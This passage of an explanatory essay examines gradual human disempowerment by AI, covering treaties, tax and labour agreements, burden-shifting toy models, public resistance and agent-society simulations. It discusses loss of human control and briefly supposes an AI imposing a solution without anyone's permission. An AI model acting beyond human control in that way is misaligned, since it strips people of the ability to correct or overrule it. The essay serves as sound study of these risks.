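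On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of AI. The second topic is closely related to gradual disempowerment, but exchanging methods doesn't oblige either country to keep any decisions under human control.

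None of the measures that companies and governments had adopted or proposed by early December would limit delegation across a whole economy or state.

| Measure | Who is bound | Main danger it addresses | What it would do about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice | Runaway self-improvement | Limits it briefly in AI research |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Accidents and misuse | Nothing |
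| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody, so far | Accidents and misunderstandings | Lets the two sides discuss it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier companies, if Congress passes it | Loss of control and misuse | Limits it in AI research for 60 to 90 days or longer |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developers, if Congress passes it | AI that nobody can control | Nothing for less powerful AI |

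### Arms control for military AI

Competition is probably fiercest between armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz expect commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and note that refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. As AI took over, operations would become too complex for people to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A country could want this even if it distrusted those people, as long as it considered them less dangerous than a fully autonomous force.

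One case used to illustrate the value of human control is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported in September 1983 that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov was supposed to notify his superiors, who might have ordered a counterattack. He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds.

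Such dangers can make restraint worthwhile even without inspections. Suppose a country that automates its forces alone would get 4, as in the game, but would run a 10% risk of an accidental war that would reduce its result by 20. Its expected result would then be 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. However, a government that trusted its technology and put the risk at 1% would still expect 3.8, and would automate. Sharing evidence about how often these systems fail could therefore support an agreement by correcting overconfident governments.

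Fujimoto and Benz base their hopes on the nuclear treaties, in which rivals limited their weapons because both sides benefited. They also explain that AI is harder to control because private companies lead its development, much of that work takes place in software, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Governments have never managed to add a formal verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war, and military AI has that problem too. Even nuclear arms control is in trouble, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

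For these reasons they accept that it may be too early for a full treaty on military AI. Countries could begin with confidence-building measures, telling one another more about their military AI without agreeing to limits. Meanwhile, researchers could test whether restricting the computing power behind military systems makes them less dangerous. If it does, inspectors could measure that computing power.

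A treaty of this kind could prevent accidents and still do little to stop rulers from becoming independent of their people. One officer who approves each missile launch may prevent a war, but soldiers' collective power to refuse orders depends on their numbers, so a treaty would have to set a minimum number of soldiers. Inspectors could count soldiers more easily than they could check whether an officer exercises judgment. In 1992, the members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact set a partial precedent by agreeing on maximum troop numbers in Europe, rather than minimums. But a foreign rival cares mainly about weapons that could be used against it, and has little reason to protect another country's citizens from their own government.

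### Tax and labour agreements

Countries could also make agreements about the economic effects of AI, and the most useful model may be the global minimum tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If a company pays only 5% in a tax haven, its home country can collect the other 10%. This makes low tax rates less effective at attracting companies, without other countries having to punish the haven.

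A tax on AI profits could work like the global minimum tax on corporations, with the countries where a company sells its services collecting any tax that a tax haven did not. That would reduce the gain from cheating, which is more reliable than trying to detect and penalise it. Large countries can still refuse to take part. In 2025, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the minimum tax after the United States threatened to retaliate. Even a perfect agreement would protect governments' revenue but not citizens' influence over their governments.

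Labour agreements come closer to protecting people's influence, because they could preserve the need for human workers. Shipping offers a model. International rules require ships to carry a document stating the minimum crew they need to sail safely, and officials in any port can board a ship and check that it has that crew. Countries could similarly agree to require human staff in power stations or police forces. But the country where a ship is registered sets the minimum, which gives owners a reason to register where the requirements are low. Power stations also stay in one country, so foreign officials would not get the chance to inspect them as they do visiting ships.

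History suggests that some major economies would stay out of such agreements. The International Labour Organization's first convention, in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day, but neither Britain nor the United States ever ratified it. An agreement on human staffing would cost member countries more and more as AI improved, so they would probably have to combine it with tariffs on goods from countries that stayed out.

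### Could central control itself disempower people?

Drago and Laine reject pauses and lockdowns because they think these measures could cause the disempowerment they are meant to prevent. Someone would need the power to stop every company and country from building AI, and whoever held that power would decide who could use the most important technology in the world. Drago and Laine raise the same objection to a single government project to build AGI on everybody's behalf, since it would control both the technology and most of the economy. They compare these plans to Marxist-Leninist theory, in which the state was supposed to take all power temporarily and then wither away. In practice, nothing made the state give up its power, and Stalin used it to oppress people.

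Drago and Laine also worry about how the authorities would enforce a ban if ordinary people could cause a catastrophe with AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers watch for suspicious behaviour. Drago and Laine expect governments to adopt centralising policies after some kinds of AI disaster and then keep the powers. They would rather prevent the disaster with defensive technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software, and want governments to fund this on the scale of the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They make an exception for restrictions on the AI of totalitarian states, because they think these would reduce the concentration of power.

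Amodei's more modest plan has drawn a similar objection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, Freedom Bunker reports. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that leading companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

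Drago and Laine quote PauseAI's admission that centralising AI might create "a single point of failure" for greedy or foolish people to exploit, and note that PauseAI offers no remedy. Casar in effect answers that the alternative is worse, because AI too powerful for humans to control would leave nobody in charge. Supporters of a halt can also reply that a body can forbid dangerous AI without possessing any, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without owning any weapons. The inspectors could not use advanced AI to rule if nobody could train it.

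This reply is convincing for a ban without exceptions, while the ban lasts. It is much less convincing for a body that grants permission, as PauseAI's would, because such a body could favour one country or company over another. Its members could reduce the danger by letting it inspect data centres but not private life, by requiring several rival countries to approve every exception, and by making its powers expire unless they renewed them. Douglas, Kulveit's co-author, expects a trade-off. He guesses that a single nationalised AI laboratory would probably make racing, misuse and misaligned AI less likely, but would make a coup more likely and leave citizens weaker against the state.

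### Causes that remain without competition

Governments and companies have reasons to delegate even if no rival is forcing them to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI administrators, besides being more obedient, could work around the clock, cost less in the long run and apply policies more consistently. If these advantages were worth three extra points to any government that delegated freely, each country in the game would get 4 if both delegated and 3 if both held back. Neither government would want an agreement, even one that inspectors could enforce perfectly, although the citizens of both countries might want it badly.

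Douglas thinks gradual disempowerment involves much more than competition, though some readers take it to be mainly that. Societies already contain habits, institutions and movements that tend to gain influence whether or not they serve anyone, and some of these can spread without competitive pressure. Technology can also strengthen particular drives within a person, as certain drugs do, until people harm themselves without making anyone more competitive. He suggests that even if a powerful world government could regulate competition, its officials would still have reasons to build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes, and AI could help them do all three. He worries that people who reduce the problem to competition will think dealing with competition is enough to solve it.

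## How the remedies affect one another

A remedy that works in one system can fail because of what happens in another. A public wealth fund, for example, would fail if the government stopped answering to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, the state and culture will keep one another in check, as they do when governments regulate markets and newspapers embarrass governments.

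### Why the three systems may not correct one another

Influence over one system can be used to change others, whether that serves people well or badly. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. States have seized property, then used their control of information to make the seizure look legitimate. So once people lose influence over one system, whoever gains it can use it on the others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies investing heavily in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites. They add that AI might be better than people at finding ways to use one system to influence another.

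The next reason is burden shifting, and the main example given is redistribution. If households live on AI income that the government distributes, the economic problem seems solved, but they now depend on the state for their security while AI is also weakening their influence over it.

Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems. Without needing to coordinate, companies resist AI rules to protect future profits, governments fund AI to keep up with rivals, and some people who have close relationships with AI try to reduce the stigma. These shared incentives matter because people normally protect themselves by relying on several things that are unlikely to fail together. If each system had an independent 20% chance of escaping human influence, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. If a single pressure drove all three, that chance could be as high as 20%. Nobody has measured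 how closely the three are linked in practice.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture matters most because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It proposes a loop in which a distorted culture produces bad politics, bad politics produces bad regulation, and bad regulation speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further. The loop is plausible, but it need not begin with culture, since the owner of the hammer factory automated without any change in values. The paper also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites a work from 2014, which is too early to establish much of that.

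### What each remedy depends on

The table applies the idea of burden shifting to the main remedies.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it then relies on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taxes and cash payments | Economy | The state | The government cuts the payments |
| Shares for individuals | Economy | The state, through its courts | Owners hold titles that nobody enforces |
| Jobs reserved for people | Economy | The state, which has to keep the law in force | Workers lose their jobs and their leverage together |
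| Human review and bans on AI decisions | Economy and state | The state, which has to inspect and punish | Review becomes a signature |
| More direct democracy | State | Culture | Manipulated opinions become law |
| Minimum numbers of human police and soldiers | State | Culture, since people must be willing to refuse orders | They obey unlawful orders |
| Rules on AI persuasion and companions | Culture | The state | The government decides what people hear |
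| AI representatives | All three | The economy, since companies build the models | Advice favours the developer |
| International agreements | All three | Other countries' governments | The race resumes |

Five of the nine remedies rely on the country's own government, so a single failure in that government could undo most of a plan that looked well diversified. The measures that protect the state rely mainly on culture, which is itself protected by rules that rely on the state.

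Legal limits have a further weakness if AI helps write and apply the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents through rules and institutions that AI agents build. A legislature could reduce this weakness by having people draft the few laws that govern AI's own powers, even if AI drafted all the others.

Remedies can also work against each other. Suppose a fund pays every adult $10,000 a year from AI profits, and a proposed law reserving jobs for people would cut those profits by a tenth. The law would cost each adult $1,000 a year, so shared ownership would give most voters a reason to oppose it. Some remedies support others. Police who can refuse unlawful orders make it riskier for a government to ignore its courts, which makes people's shares in the fund safer.

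### A toy model of burden shifting

A model with invented numbers illustrates how a remedy can succeed for years and still fail. People start with 100 units of influence over the economy and 100 over the state. Each period they keep 80% of their economic influence and 90% of their influence over the state. They then use their votes to claim a share of AI income, and this redistribution raises their economic influence by an amount equal to 20% of their current influence over the state.

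In the first period, economic influence falls to 80 and redistribution adds 20, so people seem to have lost nothing. In the second period, economic influence falls only to 98, but influence over the state has dropped to 81.

| | Economy after 10 periods | State after 10 | Economy after 30 | State after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 11 | 35 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Redistribution | 59 | 35 | 8 | 4 |
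| Redistribution that also weakens people's hold on the state | 38 | 11 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Redistribution while influence over the state stays constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Redistribution makes a large difference after ten periods, but after thirty people have lost almost all their influence. By then their economic influence comes almost entirely from what the state provides, so it shrinks at the same rate as their influence over the state, about 10% a period. More generous redistribution doesn't change that rate. Doubling redistribution would roughly double people's economic influence in the later periods, which would delay the decline by less than seven periods.

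The third row comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Under its assumptions, dependence on payments weakens people's influence over the state, so that they keep only 80% of it each period. After thirty periods they have slightly more economic influence than they would have without the remedy, but almost none of the political influence they would need to change course.

To avert the loss, people's influence over the state would have to stop falling. If it settled at 50, their economic influence would settle at 50 too. Alternatively, each kind of influence could replenish the other. If people spent money on lawyers, newspapers and campaigns, and this restored influence over the state equal to 10% of their economic influence each period, both would stay at 100. At 5%, both would eventually shrink by about 4% a period. The circle between culture and the state therefore need not lead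 to disempowerment, provided that each restores enough of what the other loses.

Real influence has no units, and people would not lose it at constant rates, so the model cannot be used to estimate how long any of this would take.

### Would people push back?

The toy model has the defect that Jedlička finds in gradual scenarios generally, which is that it contains decline but no reaction to it. He describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

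- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to.
- **Mobilisation.** People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry may form a bloc to defend it, and people who lose their jobs or autonomy may form another to oppose it.
- **Lock-in.** Early decisions can be hard to reverse. In 1846 a British law settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, and it shaped the network from then on.
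- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States.
- **Attachment and resistance.** Some people will bond with AI companions, and others will rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

Together these could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI alone. If enough people believed the warnings about AI, they might prevent the predicted events.

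Adding resistance to the model gives a rough test of how much this matters. Suppose protests, strikes and lawsuits win back, each period, 10% of the influence over the state that people have lost. Influence then settles at 50, where people lose 5 units each period and win back 5. If resistance worked like this, it would stop the decline, and gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying.

However, people's power to resist may shrink as they lose influence, as the bus drivers' power to strike did. Suppose it shrinks in proportion, so that people with half their original influence resist half as effectively. Resistance that starts at the same strength as before then leaves them with 24 units after thirty periods. That is far better than 4, but their influence is still falling and never levels off. It would level off at 50 only if resistance started twice as strong.

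The dispute is therefore about whether people can resist effectively once societies no longer need them. Jedlička's examples do not settle this. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, but acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also cites American screenwriters, who demanded protection from AI in 2023, when studios still depended on their scripts.

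His point about anticipation is stronger, because people who act on a warning still have most of their influence. Lock-in could also help them, since a good rule they win early might remain after they have lost the power to win it again, but it could equally preserve a bad rule. Differences between countries make a uniform global decline less likely, although a country that protected its citizens would still face competition from those that did not.

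Jedlička considers the outcome of major upheavals indeterminate and does not claim that resistance will succeed. He notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment much as the gradual scenarios describe. His critique is a good reason to reject any timetable that assumes a passive public, but remedies are still needed, and organised resistance is one way people would obtain them.

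### Research on whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues think a lasting solution probably needs ecosystem alignment, and suggest that research on it draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. Researchers have begun work on several parts of the problem, mostly without calling it ecosystem alignment.

#### Agents made of agents

A company or a state can pursue aims that none of its members chose. A theory of ecosystem alignment would have to explain when a system can succeed without harming its parts.

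Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer a small piece of such a theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent as a set of probabilities that reflect how strongly it favours each outcome. To form a group, they raise each member's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the members' results for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to 100%. Each member scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. A member gains from joining if its expected score is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

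Suppose a bus company and its drivers' union are choosing between three timetables. The company puts 90% on A, 9% on B and 1% on C, while the union puts 90% on A, 1% on B and 9% on C. If they join forces with equal weights, the group puts about 94% on A, their shared favourite, and about 3% on each of the others. Both gain, because the expected score rises from −0.36 to −0.32 for each.

Lee and colleagues prove that a group can't benefit all its members when there are only two outcomes, because one of two differing agents can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, groups exist in which everybody gains. But some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one member loses whatever weights they choose. A member can also gain from joining a larger group while one of its own parts loses, as when a union benefits from a deal that leaves its night drivers worse off.

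That last result makes precise the worry that a society could flourish while its people did not. But the paper is about components inside neural networks, and applying it to societies is a large step. It also takes its members' weights as given. In a real society, the weights represent people's influence, and the problem is that this influence may shrink.

#### Simulated societies

Researchers can also study how AI agents govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it ran short. In some groups, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight AI models. The table shows the share of groups that completed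 every round without losing an agent.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough | 5% | 5% |
| Too few | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too few, but with a full treasury at the start | Not tested | 27.5% |

The gain when fish were plentiful was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only suggestive. The treasury made a clearer difference. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out, but in ten of the eleven successful groups all five members survived. When fish were scarce and there was no treasury, agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but then voted the proposal down.

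In a separate test, agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55% when the same law would take effect only in a later round. Letting them read the full program did not eliminate the difference. This is another case of agenda control, since whoever designs the preview strongly influences which laws pass.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five larger simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had roles such as engineer or mediator, could use more than 120 tools, and could pass proposals with 70% approval. Four towns each ran on a different company's AI model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. All five started with the same roles and rules, but the results ranged from stable government to the loss of the entire population. The differences were visible within the first week, and the same models behaved differently in the mixed town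 than in their own towns.

There was only one town of each type, so chance may explain some of these differences. But if the finding about the mixed town holds up, testing each AI system separately would not reveal how a society of them will behave. Regulators would also have to test the mixtures of systems that people use.

Neither experiment included people, so the results can show how AI agents make rules for one another, but not whether humans living among them would keep any influence. Researchers could add human players who depended on the agents for food or information, make these players gradually less useful, and record when their votes stopped affecting the laws.

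#### Aligning institutions along with AI

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. They argue that those values become distorted as they pass through a chain of institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures this as daily active users, advertisers count how often their adverts appear, and investors look at quarterly revenue, so an AI system can serve each organisation perfectly and still leave the user lonely.

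Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how AI systems and institutions represent what people want. A list of preferences doesn't show which are considered values and which are habits or addictions, and a written principle may be little more than a political slogan. They would instead record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values.

Moral Graph Elicitation is an existing method that shows what this could look like. An AI interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first answers "Don't do it" may, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation, and the method combines their judgements to find the values the group considers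 wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is a impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject. But Edelman and colleagues concede that the wider approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. It also does more to inform institutions about what people value than to make them act on it. A platform that knew exactly what its users valued would still earn its money from adverts. The method would help most where an institution already had to answer to people, for example if a court could overrule a regulator that ignored the results.

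#### No agreed destination

None of this research describes a good outcome. Kulveit and colleagues write that there is no compelling picture of how highly capable AI could be part of society while people kept meaningful influence. They add that it is unclear what it means for a large, complex system to serve individuals who are used to thinking on a much smaller scale.

Remedies are hard to judge without an agreed goal. The former bus driver might end up with a comfortable income, some shares, a vote and a loyal AI representative, but do nothing that anyone needs. Some people would call that a success, while others would call it being a well-kept pet. Until a government decides between these views, it cannot know whether to spend its effort on dividends or on keeping people in essential jobs.

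A more modest standard, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is whether people could still take back what they have delegated. To apply it, an assessor has to examine both an AI system and the people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives around it. The standard leaves open what an ideal society would be, but people with very different ideals could accept it because each would want to be able to correct a mistake. The driver's comfortable life would meet the standard only if people like the driver could still change the arrangement.

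### Leaving the problem to later AI

One possible response to how little anyone knows is to wait for AI to work out the answer. If developers succeed in aligning AI, it could compare thousands of possible institutions, find their weaknesses and propose something better than people would invent. On this view, researchers should concentrate on alignment now, and premature rules might lock in bad ideas. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people will have powerful AI to help them face this slow danger. Even one of Kulveit's co-authors guesses that a full theory may have to wait for such AI.

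This is a strong argument about research, but people would also need the power to act on what the AI told them. If it advised breaking up the largest AI companies or restoring human control of the police, somebody would have to overcome the companies and officials who benefited from the existing arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people's influence may decline as practical ways to contest or replace AI systems disappear. For example, a ministry that can no longer function without its AI systems cannot follow even good advice to remove them.

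Whose AI does the work also matters. An AI system aligned with a company will help that company, which may want help protecting its position. An AI system with enough power could impose a solution without anyone's permission, but people would then have regained their influence only because the AI chose to give it back.

The toy model can represent this as a deadline. Suppose people need at least 30 units of influence over the state to put the AI's answer into effect. They have 31 after eleven periods but only 28 after twelve, so an answer that arrives in the twelfth period comes too late. Redistribution doesn't change the deadline, but it makes the deadline easier to overlook, because people still have about 50 units of economic influence when it passes.

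Waiting is therefore reasonable only if people protect their ability to act in the meantime. That would mean keeping enough trained staff to replace an AI system, making governments' emergency powers expire, and preserving courts that can enforce an unwelcome reform. If such measures let people keep 95% of their influence over the state each period instead of 90%, they would still have enough influence after 23 periods, so an answer found in the twentieth would come in time.
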